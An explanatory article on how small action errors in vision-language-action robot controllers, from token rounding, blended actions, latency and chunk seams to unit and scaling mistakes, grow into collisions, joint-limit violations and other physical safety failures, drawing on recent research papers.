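# How small action errors in AI-controlled robots become physical safety failures

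## How does an AI model's output become robot motion, and what counts as a safety failure?

An AI model that controls a robot takes in camera images several times a second and computes where the robot's joints or hand should go next. Lower-level controllers then convert those values into motor torque. A low-level action error is a difference between the motor command the robot should receive and the one its controller or AI model issues. The difference may be a few millimetres at the hand, or a hundredth of a radian (about half a degree) at one joint. Often the error does no harm, but sometimes the arm hits something, a joint reaches the end of its travel, or the hand presses on an object hard enough to damage it.

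Much current research on AI-controlled robots uses vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and often the robot's joint readings, and outputs robot actions. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as the dominant approach to general-purpose learned robot control and notes that the best open models succeed in 93 to 98% of runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

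For example, a table-mounted arm with seven joints might be told to place a cup beside a glass. The cup is already in the arm's gripper, which engineers call the end effector, a general term for the hand or tool at the end of an arm. Correct placement leaves a 2 cm gap between the cup and the glass.

### From camera image to motor torque

To produce a command, the VLA in *π0.7* (2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, takes in up to four camera views and the current angle of every joint. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical VLA into three parts. A visual encoder converts each image into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into robot actions. Some decoders choose each value from a fixed set of bins, much as a chatbot picks its next word. Others output continuous numbers,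 often by starting from random noise and refining it over several passes.

Most vision-language-action models predict a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, from each observation. The robot executes part of the chunk before switching to the model's next output. Physical Intelligence's model, for example, predicts 50 actions, and the robot executes the first 15 or 25. At 50 actions per second, the robot moves for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds based on a single observation.

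The models output actions in chunks because they run more slowly than the motor controllers. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, say one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. On an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card, *Z-sight* (2026) measured 60 milliseconds per chunk for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, 120.5 for the older Physical Intelligence model described in *π0.5* (2025), and 155.9 for the slowest of the five models.

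Other setups take far longer to respond. *vla.cpp* (2026) ran a small VLA on a UR10e industrial arm with a task similar to the one above, carrying a cup to a basket and releasing it. The time from request to response ranged from 111 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds, depending on the computing backend. The arm executed 25 actions at 20 per second and then waited for the next chunk, so its effective rate ranged from 17.7 actions per second on the fastest backend to 5.0 on the slowest. All the failures in the 80 runs happened at the release step.

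*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this stop-and-wait arrangement synchronous execution. In asynchronous execution, the computer prepares the next chunk while the arm carries out the previous one. If computing a chunk takes 100 milliseconds and each action takes 50 milliseconds, the first two actions of each new chunk are out of date when it arrives, so the robot skips them. In both arrangements, the arm acts on an outdated image, which is itself a source of error.

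The actions in the chunk then have to become joint targets. Forward kinematics calculates the hand's position from the joint angles, and it always has exactly one answer. Inverse kinematics calculates joint angles that would put the hand in a wanted position and orientation. For a seven-joint arm, it usually has many answers, because the elbow can swing while the hand stays still, but it has none if the point is out of reach. A VLA that outputs joint angles doesn't need inverse kinematics. If it outputs hand poses, a solver converts them to joint angles and so determines where the elbow goes.

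Last comes the servo loop, a controller that compares each joint's target with its measured angle and sets a torque to close the gap. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give a common form of the law, which in words is:

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) + B × (target speed − measured speed) + f

Here K is the stiffness of the joint, B is its damping, and f compensates for known loads such as gravity. With a K of 600 newton-metres per radian, a gap of 0.01 radian produces 6 newton-metres of torque. Zhang and Deng write that this loop runs at up to 1,000 cycles a second (1 kHz), with faster loops beneath it that regulate the motor current. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* also gives a rate of 1 kHz for commands to the company's arm, which is common in research laboratories. At that rate, the servo runs 20 times for each action in a 50 Hz chunk,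 and 500 times during the half-second of motion based on one set of images.

Those 500 cycles bring the arm closer to its target without checking the target itself. If the glass is in the way, the servo responds as it would to any other gap between target and measurement. The torque grows, as Zhang and Deng describe, until something yields or a limit trips. Some systems have no check elsewhere either. The mobile robots in *π0.5* took arm targets directly from the model at 50 Hz, and simple servo loops tracked them without trajectory planning or collision detection. On such a robot, a target 3 cm too far left moves the cup off course by the same distance, into the glass.

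### Kinds of action, and what an error of 0.01 means in each

The physical effect of an error of 0.01 in the output depends on what the number represents. In nearly all VLA work, according to Zhang and Deng, it is a position, either of the joints or of the hand. It can also be a velocity or a torque. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) points out that torque commands give the policy (a learned model that maps observations to actions) full control over the robot, but require it to handle the arm's geometry and dynamics by itself. With any other kind of action, a lower-level controller calculates the torque.

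Suppose an error of 0.01 persists for half a second, or 25 actions, on an arm that measures 0.6 m from the faulty joint to the cup.

| Kind of action | What the error is | How far the cup ends up from its proper place |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.01 radian at one joint | 6 mm |
| End-effector position | 0.01 m at the hand | 10 mm |
| End-effector displacement, each step counted from the previous command | 0.01 m at every step | up to 250 mm |
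| Joint velocity | 0.01 radian per second | 3 mm, growing steadily |
| Joint torque | 0.01 newton-metre | under 1 mm, growing with the square of time |

The torque figure assumes a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² and no friction. Friction in a real gearbox would probably absorb such a small error entirely.

The 250 mm is a worst case, in which all 25 errors point the same way. Errors of random sign would leave the cup about 50 mm off. The total error also depends heavily on the point from which each displacement is measured. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares displacements measured from the previous predicted step with displacements measured from the robot's pose at the start of the chunk. It proves that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the chunk's length when each displacement is measured from the previous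 step. Measuring from the start of the chunk leaves each error at its original size, as absolute positions do. On a real arm, measuring from the start of the chunk scored about 10% higher on average.

The frame of reference matters as much. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a hand at 0.10 m makes the same movement whether the command is an absolute target of 0.12 m or a displacement of +0.02 m. Rotating the frame by 90 degrees turns the same +0.02 m into a sideways movement, which may take the cup towards the glass.

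Even when every convention is right, how far a command moves the robot, and so whether the command is correct, depends on the controller that executes it. In the simulated arm that Cui and colleagues tested, the controller ran at 20 Hz and achieved only about 17% of a requested displacement before the next command arrived. The VLAs had learned to compensate in training and routinely output displacements close to the 5 cm maximum. When the researchers slowed the controller to 5 Hz, the arm covered about 64% of each request. The same output now moved the arm nearly four times as far, and average success across eight models fell from 0.932 to 0.153.

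### Action errors, plan errors and perception errors

A robot putting down a cup can knock over a glass because of different kinds of error. If it lets go of the cup before lowering its hand, the steps are in the wrong order, which is a plan error. Better motor control would only carry out that mistake more accurately. If a reflection hides the edge of the glass, the model might misjudge the glass's position by 3 cm and move the cup accurately to a spot that isn't free, which is a perception error. If the model locates the glass correctly and puts the steps in the right order but still outputs a target 2 cm too far to the left, that is a low-level action error.

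Published classifications match this division only in part. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, distinguishes planning errors, in which the task is broken into the wrong steps, from execution errors, in which the robot fails to complete a step. A misjudged glass would count as an execution error. *WorldFailBench* (2026) uses nearly the same two classes and adds one for failures that an annotator cannot assign, for instance because something blocks the view of the decisive contact. Its labels describe only visible behaviour, not causes inside the model.

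Annotators for *In-Context VLA* (2026) assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at fault: wrong or missing visual evidence, a failure to connect that evidence to the object in the instruction, or a correct plan with imprecise motion. For VLA-Talker, one of the systems tested, imprecise motion was the main remaining cause of failure, and it occurred in cluttered placements with a lot of contact. Setting a cup down next to a glass is a milder example of such a placement.

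The share of failures that come from motion depends heavily on the test. In *APT* (2026), the π0.5 model failed all 20 runs of a test with chained tasks, and none of the failures was physical. It chose the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong moment in 12 runs and went for the wrong target in the other 8. Physical failures were more prominent in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a low-cost real arm. π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures among the models compared, but unstable grasps and fruitless repeated movements were common for all of them. Neither result gives a general figure, because each test mostly reveals the kind of failure its tasks are built around, whether misunderstood instructions or slips in grasping.

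A robot can recognize an obstacle correctly and still fail to navigate around it. *VLAN* (2026), a study of navigation around obstacles, scored naming the obstacle separately from movement. In 23.3% of one model's runs, the model named the obstacle correctly but the movement failed. The paper acknowledges that the model may still have misjudged where the obstacle was. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that when a gripper closes without securing a cup, the miss alone does not show whether the position estimate was stale, the grasp was unsuitable or the movement was late.

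Separating the causes takes an experiment. Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of random noise to the arm position that their simulated controller used for its own corrections, and one VLA's success rate fell from 0.960 to 0.470. When they added the same amount of noise only to the position reported to the VLA, its success rate did not change, probably because the model was locating the arm by camera. The camera, instruction and model were the same in both runs, so the drop came from errors in how the controller carried out the model's commands, at least in simulation.

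### Collisions, joint limits, infeasible contacts and falls

A collision is unintended contact between the robot, or something it is holding, and an object, a person or another part of the robot. The cup brushing the glass on the way down is a collision, but the arm's log may not show it. *Struct Errors*, part of the documentation for the widely used robot software framework ROS, defines a detected collision on a Franka arm as a torque passing a threshold. The log can therefore miss a light brush, or record a collision when the robot sets something down firmly on purpose.

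A joint limit is a bound on a joint's angle, speed or torque, and a joint-limit violation is a command or movement beyond it. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the values for its Research 3 arm. The fourth joint, the elbow, may turn only between about −176 and −7 degrees. The first four joints may move at up to 2.62 radians (150 degrees) a second and exert up to 87 newton-metres, while the last three may exert up to 12 newton-metres. If a command breaks one of the required angle or speed limits, the arm aborts the motion at once. It applies the angle limits again after inverse kinematics, because a hand position that looks safe can require an elbow angle outside the joint's limits. Manufacturers also limit quantities that aren't specific to one joint. The violations in Universal Robots' *C191 Safety system violation* include tool speed, power and momentum.

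An infeasible contact is a commanded contact that the robot cannot carry out safely, because it would have to pass through a solid object or exceed a force limit. Contact alone is not a fault, since the cup has to touch the table. But if the target is 1 cm below the table surface, the hand cannot reach it, and the servo presses the cup against the wood with a force that depends on the arm's stiffness. This can happen even when every joint is well within its range.

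Legged robots can also fall, which here means losing balance and landing on a body part other than the feet. A humanoid setting down the cup has to stay balanced while its arm moves, and an error in a leg command can make the whole robot fall. Stopping the motors is usually safe for an arm on a table, but it may cause a legged robot to fall.

All four are events that can happen without causing harm. For example, a torque limit might trip and cause the arm to make a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by its own monitoring, with the cup still in the air. The task has failed, but nobody is hurt. On another run, a gripper finger shoves the glass 3 cm across the table, and the cup ends up in the right place. A test that checks only the cup's final position records a success, although the same shove against a full glass of hot tea, or a hand, could have injured someone.

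## Where do small action errors come from?

### Rounding and wrong tokens

Some VLAs output actions as tokens, the numbered units from which a language model builds text. A joint angle can take any value within its range, but the model has a fixed list of tokens, so it has to round. The most common method is binning. *OAT* (2026) describes it as taking the range of each action dimension in the training data, rescaling it to run from −1 to 1 and dividing it into equal bins. The model then predicts a bin number. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives 256 bins per dimension as typical. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, makes room for them by replacing the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary.

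Suppose a shoulder joint covers 2 radians in the training data, so each of the 256 bins is 0.0078 radians wide. If the decoder returns the middle of the bin, rounding puts the joint off by at most half a bin, or about 0.004 radians. On an arm that reaches 0.8 m from that joint, this shifts the hand by at most about 3 mm. If seven joints are each off by half a bin in the worst direction and are 0.4 m from the hand on average, the errors add up to about 11 mm, although in practice some of them usually cancel.

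More bins reduce the rounding error, but *TokenPB* (2026), which uses bins to score candidate actions, reports diminishing returns beyond 1,024. In the example above, 1,024 bins would cut the error from one joint to 0.8 mm. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about action tokens in general. The gap between an action and the version recovered from its tokens must be small enough for the robot to work at all, but once it is, a smaller gap does not predict better performance.

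A wrongly predicted token can cause a much larger error than rounding. If the correct bin is 100, predicting 101 puts the hand 6 mm off, while predicting 200 puts the joint target off by 0.78 radians and the hand's target off by more than 60 cm, about 200 times the largest rounding error. The decoder will not detect the mistake, because every bin number stands for a valid value. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) notes that any sequence of the expected length decodes to an action chunk.

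Standard training does little to make near misses more likely than wild ones. It rewards the model for putting probability on the correct token and treats bins 101 and 200 as equally wrong. *CAP* (2026) describes a related problem with tokenisers that learn their own codes for actions. During training, the robot's model receives only the token numbers, so it loses the information about which codes stand for similar movements. The share of correct tokens is therefore a poor guide to physical error. *PoLAR* (2026) measures physical error more directly by running a VLA once with the correct tokens and once with the model's own predictions, then comparing the two ten-step chunks the decoder produces.

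Binning also produces long outputs. A chunk of 50 actions for a seven-joint arm needs 350 tokens, which take time to generate. Newer tokenisers compress the chunk first. *ActionPiece* (2026) explains how one of them, FAST, converts the chunk into frequencies, rounds the coefficients and merges common sequences into single tokens. A wrong bin displaces one joint at one step, but a wrong coefficient distorts the movement throughout the chunk, because each coefficient describes a wave that runs through all of it.

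### Blending two safe actions

Models that output continuous numbers avoid rounding, but they can blend actions that should stay separate. Suppose the glass now stands between the arm and the place where the cup should go, with a low shelf above it, so the arm has to pass to the left or right. The training data includes both paths, so the model has learned both. If it averages them, the arm will hit the glass.

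Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, analyse this problem mathematically. They define a physical-validity test, a function that takes the robot's true state and a proposed action and returns 1 if carrying out the action would respect the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. For an action chunk, the test covers every state along the way as well as the last one. An action that scores 0 is called an action hallucination, after the usual term for a chatbot's false statements. Examples include passing through a solid object and exceeding a joint limit. A 3 mm error that leaves the cup clear of the glass is not a hallucination, because the result is still physically allowed.

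Their first result, which they call the topological barrier, concerns models that turn random noise into actions. It assumes that:

- a small change in the noise causes only a small change in the action
- the noise comes from a connected range, such as a bell curve, in which every region has some chance of coming up
- the safe actions in the robot's current state form at least two separate groups, and every unsafe action has a margin of other unsafe actions around it
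- the model sometimes produces actions from each of two groups.

According to the lemma, the probability of an unsafe action is greater than zero under these assumptions. The proof starts with one noise value that sends the arm left and another that sends it right. As the noise changes gradually from the first value to the second, the action also changes gradually. Since no continuous path of safe actions connects the two groups, the action must become unsafe somewhere on the way. Noise values close to that point also give unsafe actions, and together they have a nonzero chance of being drawn.

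More training data or better optimisation cannot remove this probability while the assumptions hold. The lemma gives no size for it, though, and it could be one in a billion. A second theorem supplies a lower bound, which depends mainly on the ratio W/L. W is half the width of the unsafe gap between the groups. L is the fastest rate at which the action can change as the noise changes. For two equally likely groups, and leaving out a small correction for extreme noise values, the bound works out as:

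probability of an unsafe action ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Suppose the hand must pass at least 8 cm to one side of the glass's centre, so the gap is 16 cm wide and W is 8 cm. If one unit of noise can shift the path by at most 1.6 m, W/L is 0.05 and at least 4% of the outputs fall in the gap. If one unit can shift it by at most 0.8 m, at least 8% do. A smoother model makes this problem worse, because its path crosses from left to right over a wider range of noise values. Engineers usually prefer smooth models anyway, because smoothness goes with stable training and steady movement.

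Soh and Lim tested the theory on small models whose actions were points in a flat band. The safe points lay in horizontal strips with forbidden gaps between them. Soh and Lim trained two common kinds of noise-based generator, a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, only on safe points, and drew a million samples for each setting. Both models produced some points in the gaps. The rate of these errors rose with W/L and, in the results they plot, roughly in proportion to the number of strips. They have not measured the effect in a full VLA, where L is much harder to estimate.

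The lemma's assumptions do not always hold. The lemma does not apply to a model that always goes left, though such a model has no alternative when the left side is blocked. It also does not apply if the shelf is removed, because the arm can then lift the cup over the glass, and the paths over the top join the left and right paths into one connected group. Soh and Lim point out that very small movements often form a single safe group too, because shifting the hand by a millimetre is usually safe in any direction. Chunks tend to bring the problem back, since a chunk commits the robot to a longer stretch of one path or the other.

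The paper proposes making the choice between left and right discrete. The model first picks a side, for instance with a token, and a continuous generator then fills in the movement for that side alone. The paper cites two such systems that outperformed their continuous counterparts, but calls this support only suggestive. The planning part of the model now chooses the side, and it can make errors of its own. The paper also derives a separate limit for tasks with tight tolerances, where even a single group of safe actions is hard to hit.

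### Acting on an old image

If an arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and the model works from an image that is 200 milliseconds old, the arm is already 100 mm past where the image shows it. If the model outputs absolute positions, the first targets in its new chunk of actions may lie behind the hand, making the arm jerk backwards. If it outputs displacements, each one starts from the wrong place, and the whole movement shifts by up to 100 mm. Skipping the out-of-date actions at the start of the chunk helps in both cases, but only if the arm moved during those 200 milliseconds as the new chunk assumes.

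Much of the delay comes from the size of the models. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, takes 46 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 to process its inputs before it starts on the actions. When the model runs on a separate computer, even a good wired network adds 13 milliseconds. A version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed still needed 321 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. A robot that takes 50 actions a second would take 16 actions in that time.

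Slow tasks with a wide margin for error can tolerate such delays, but performance drops on precise ones. In simulated tests by Wen and colleagues, old images most affected two tasks, grasping an object and setting it down. Asynchronous execution raised success rates in several settings, and much of the gain came from removing the pauses between chunks. But with a 200-millisecond delay, it did not consistently restore the success rate the model reached on those two tasks without delay.

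A robot takes even longer to respond to a sudden event, because the event may happen just after the camera has taken its picture. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that an asynchronous robot's reaction time is spread evenly between the computing delay alone and that delay plus the time the robot spends on each chunk before the next computation starts. On an RTX 4060, a cheaper graphics card, π0.5 took 303 milliseconds to compute each chunk, and its average reaction time was 470 milliseconds. A person's hand moving at 1 m/s covers 47 cm in that time. With synchronous execution, the average was 622 milliseconds.

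### Seams between action chunks

Two successive chunks may each be reasonable and still not fit together. In an example from Black and colleagues, the current chunk takes the arm above an obstacle, but the model then computes a new chunk that goes below it. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already moving up, and switching to the new path requires a sudden, very high acceleration.

Averaging the overlapping parts of the two chunks, a method known as temporal ensembling, reduces the jump, but the average of a path above the obstacle and a path below it may hit the obstacle. This is the same error as in the glass example, except that here the blending happens outside the model.

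Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking instead. It borrows from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. Suppose the delay is six actions. The robot will carry out the next six actions of the old chunk whatever the model computes, so the method fixes those six as the beginning of the new chunk, and the model generates the rest as a continuation. At each generation step, a correction pulls the new chunk towards the old one. The pull is at full strength for the six fixed actions, weakens over the rest of the overlap and disappears where the old chunk ends. When the researchers applied the pull only to the fixed actions, the new chunk could still change direction abruptly.

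The first comparison used 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with random noise added to the actions and 2,048 runs for each data point. Averaging did poorly even with no delay. Real-time chunking performed best under delay, and its lead widened as the delay grew.

The tests on physical robots included 480 runs and 28 hours of movement. The researchers used π0.5 to control a pair of six-joint arms in six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They ran each method ten times per task. Computing a chunk took 97 milliseconds with real-time chunking and 76 with the other methods, and the local network added 10 to 20 more. The researchers then repeated the tests with 100 and with 200 milliseconds of artificial delay.

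Two versions of averaging worked with no added delay. With an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds, both made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Averaging was therefore usable at a total delay of about 90 milliseconds, including computing and network time, but not at about 190. The paper does not isolate the cause of the oscillation. Averaging may contribute by mixing predictions from images of different ages, so that corrections arrive late and overshoot. The protective stops worked as intended, but each one also ended the task.

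Real-time chunking lost no throughput (the share of a task completed per unit of time) at either added delay, while the throughput of synchronous execution fell steadily. Some of that drop was time spent waiting, but real-time chunking still finished tasks sooner when the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. Its final score was much higher than that of synchronous execution in candle lighting, the most delicate task and the only one in which the robot could not try again.

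### Correcting for the delay

A robot can move smoothly from one action chunk to the next and still make the wrong movement. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the jump between two chunks from a mismatch within a single chunk. While the model is computing, the robot carries out actions that it chose from an earlier image, and those actions may no longer suit the scene. Since real-time chunking appeared, researchers have tried to correct several parts of this mismatch.

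The inpainting itself takes computing time, which adds delay. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved this work into training. They gave the model the first few actions of a recorded chunk, as if the robot had already committed to them, and trained it to produce the rest. They varied the number of given actions at random to imitate different delays. On a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, with about the same success rate and speed as before. In simulation, it did better than the original method at delays of two steps or more. But engineers have to decide in advance which delays to train for.

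Both versions keep the chunks consistent with each other, but as *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out, neither explicitly allows for how far the robot moves during the computation. In *VLASH* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues account for this movement. The actions the robot will carry out while the model is computing are already known, so software can add them to the robot's current position and give the model the position where the new chunk will begin. That was not enough, because existing VLAs tended to make little use of the robot's reported position. They therefore trained the model on the same image paired with several later positions, each with its own correct actions, so that it could not rely on the image alone.

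In simulation, with a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% when the robot simply switched to each new chunk as it arrived. In table tennis against a person, a robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with synchronous execution, simple switching or real-time chunking.

FASTER shortens the wait for the first action. Without it, the models refine all the actions in a chunk together, typically over ten passes, and release none until the last pass. Lu and colleagues found that roughly the first ten actions settle after only a few passes, probably because they are easier to predict from the current image than later ones. FASTER finishes the first action in one pass and sends it to the robot while the model refines the others. For X-VLA, another open model, the time to the first action on the RTX 4060 fell from 400 to 129 milliseconds, and the average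 reaction time fell from 600 to 229. The researchers acknowledge that the faster sampling may make the actions slightly less accurate.

All these methods still use an old image. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged but adds a small network that predicts what the VLA's image features will be when the new chunk starts. The network uses the old image, the actions already under way and a corrected estimate of the arm's position. The researchers compared this method with earlier ones on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, using π0.5 and delays of 5 to 20 steps.

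| Method | Success at 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to each new chunk as it arrives | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 87.8% | 84.3% | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Training-time conditioning | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

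In simulation, averaging does slightly better than real-time chunking at the longer delays, but on the physical arms it could not run at all with a delay of about 190 milliseconds. These results do not contradict each other, because the robots and tasks were different. But a simulated success rate counts finished tasks, so it can miss an oscillation that would trip the protective stop on a physical arm. Real-time chunking's performance also drops far more in this table than it did in its developers' tests. Those tests mostly allowed retries and measured throughput, and the figures here come from the developers of a competing method.

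Another experiment, with the much smaller model SmolVLA, shows how much of the loss comes from the old image. With no correction and no skipping of out-of-date actions, the success rate was 26.1% at a delay of 5 steps and 0.7% at 20. Correcting the arm's position raised these rates to 45.9% and 5.8%. Adding the predicted image features raised them to 74.1% and 67.5%, and added about 3 milliseconds of computing.

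The added network can anticipate changes that the robot itself causes, such as its gripper moving across the image. But if a person reaches towards the cup after the camera has taken the image, none of the network's inputs contain that movement. *PACT-VLA* (2026) generates several candidate chunks from the old image, then uses a new image, taken just before the robot has to commit, to choose between them. In simulation, at a delay of four steps, this improved success by 15 percentage points over real-time chunking. The new image can only help if one of the candidates suits the changed scene.

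### Units, frames and scaling

Some errors arise when engineers connect a working model to a robot. The model outputs bare numbers, and the software around it has to supply their units, frame of reference and scale. A mistake in any of these affects every action in the same way, so averaging and retrying do not correct it.

Confusing units usually causes a large error. If the controller reads a displacement of 0.5 degrees as 0.5 radians, the joint turns 57 times too far, and a hand 0.8 m away moves 40 cm instead of 7 mm. Errors in the coordinate frame can be harder to notice. If the software's record of the robot's orientation is wrong by 3 degrees, a target 0.6 m away shifts sideways by 31 mm. Close to the base the shift is only a few millimetres, so a quick test there might miss the error.

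Scaling errors come from the conversion between robot commands and the scaled values that models use in training. For example, a tokeniser described in *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) represents each chunk of commands as a set of coefficients. The software divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data before rounding, then reverses the scaling after decoding to recover the commands. The robot therefore needs the same statistics that the developers used in training. Suppose a joint covered ±1 radian in the training data, but the robot loads a file for another arm with a range of ±1.5 radians. An output of 0.4 should mean 0.4 radians but becomes 0.6. At a reach of 0.8 m, the hand goes 16 cm too far. Checking the model alone would not reveal the error, because the model's output is correct.

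Correcting for delay can introduce another error if the software confuses displacements with absolute positions. VLASH predicts the arm's position by adding the pending actions to its current position if they are displacements, or by taking the last one if they are absolute positions. If the hand is at 0.30 m and the next two absolute targets are 0.31 and 0.32 m, software that wrongly added all three would give the model a predicted position of 0.93 m instead of 0.32 m.

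Cui and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch between models and their robot software in simulation. With a slower controller, the same VLAs failed most of their runs.

An integration error repeats, so engineers can look for it by replaying a recorded demonstration through the finished system and comparing the arm's path with the original. A worn joint can also cause a steady offset, even when the software is correct. A mistake in units tends to show up at the first movement, when the arm lurches or trips a limit. If the stored range is only 2% too wide, however, a joint 1 radian from the middle of that range misses its target by 0.02 radians. This trips no limit, but it puts the hand 16 mm off, which is most of the 2 cm gap between the cup and the glass.

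## When does a small error fade, and when does it grow?

Suppose a policy adds 1 mm of error to the hand's position at every step. How far off course the hand ends up depends on what happens to each millimetre afterwards, which a simple recursion can describe:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + e

Here x(t) is the deviation from the correct path after t steps, e is the new error at each step, and a is the factor by which the existing deviation grows or shrinks in one step. With e = 1 mm and no deviation at the start, the results are:

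| a | Deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | settles at 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | grows exponentially |

At 50 actions per second, 50 steps take one second. If the cup starts 2 cm from the glass, it reaches the glass after 12 steps with a = 1.1 and after 20 steps with a = 1, but never reaches it with a = 0.9. Making the policy more accurate helps much less when a is above 1. Halving e halves the final deviation at a = 0.9, but at a = 1.1 it only delays the same deviation by about seven steps.

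The value of a depends on the robot, its environment and its policy. An arm that follows displacement commands stays where a wrong command left it, so without any correction a is 1. If the policy's next command removes a tenth of the deviation, a falls to 0.9, and if it adds a tenth, a rises to 1.1. Overcorrection can also make the deviation grow, with the hand swinging further to each side in turn, and outdated camera images make this more likely. A funnel-shaped socket reduces the deviation by guiding a plug towards its centre, while a box pushed off-centre tends to turn away from the finger, which increases it. A real robot can deviate in many directions, each with its own growth factor, and these factors change as it moves.

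### Leaving the demonstrations

VLAs learn mostly by imitating the recorded actions of people operating the robot. In the recordings, the cup nearly always approaches the table along a sensible path, so the model learns what to do on that path. If the cup drifts 2 cm off it, the images and joint angles may no longer resemble anything in the training data. The next command may then be less accurate and move the cup even further away. Researchers call this compounding error. A safety filter that changes a command can also cause it by moving the robot off the path the model has learned.

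Early theory suggested that the growth of errors was limited. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the loss grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, a result recounted in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). If a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss, the expected number of mistakes is Hε. Each mistake can add at most H to the loss, so the expected loss is at most H²ε. With 100 steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the expected loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100.

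This argument works for discrete choices, such as picking the next word. A joint angle is a continuous number, so a policy almost never reproduces the expert's exact value. Every action then counts as a mistake, which makes ε equal to 1 and the limit of H² useless. Rounding the angles into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can itself compound.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

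Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can fail badly even on tasks that look easy. In their main theorem, the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The expert also acts smoothly and predictably. For some of these tasks, the imitator's error when it runs the system for H steps is still at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the imitator is.

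Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. More demonstrations lower the starting error, but a quantity that grows by 5% a step doubles every 14 steps. If the starting error is halved, the error still reaches the same size only 14 steps later.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Imagine a state with two coordinates, height and sideways offset. In one region, the demonstrations vary in height but always have a sideways offset of zero. They show how the expert responds to height, but not how it would respond to a sideways error. The imitator has to fill this gap with some response of its own, k. When a parameter in the construction is set to 1/8, each step multiplies a sideways error by:

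- 1.125 + k in system A
- −0.969 + k in system B.

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. That requires k to be below −0.125 in system A and above −0.031 in system B, so no single value works for both, and the demonstrations do not show which system is the real one. Even the best compromise value of k lets the error grow by about 4.7% per step in both systems.

Both systems would have remained stable if the imitator had done nothing. In system A, this stability depends on a coupling between height and sideways offset, which damps sideways errors. The expert's response to height cancels the coupling, so an imitator that copies this response correctly also removes the damping. The first sideways error comes from another region, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the imitator can only approximate from a finite number of examples.

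The theorem requires the imitator to act smoothly and on the current state alone, with any randomness in its actions the same in every state. The imitator gets no practice or further help from the expert after the demonstrations, and it does not know the system's dynamics. If it did, it could rule out responses that make errors grow. The theorem holds for any training algorithm. The result is worse if the system may be unstable by itself. The error can then grow as fast as 2^H, up to a cap, for any policy learned only from the expert's demonstrations, provided the system has enough dimensions.

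The researchers also simulated a system of the kind used in the proof. As they trained an ordinary network to copy the expert, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it deviated more when it ran the system. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the stable system damped each random push. A diffusion model did better than the ordinary network, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. The system was built to be hard, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to a typical robot. But the experiment shows that a low error on recorded data does not establish that a policy is stable.

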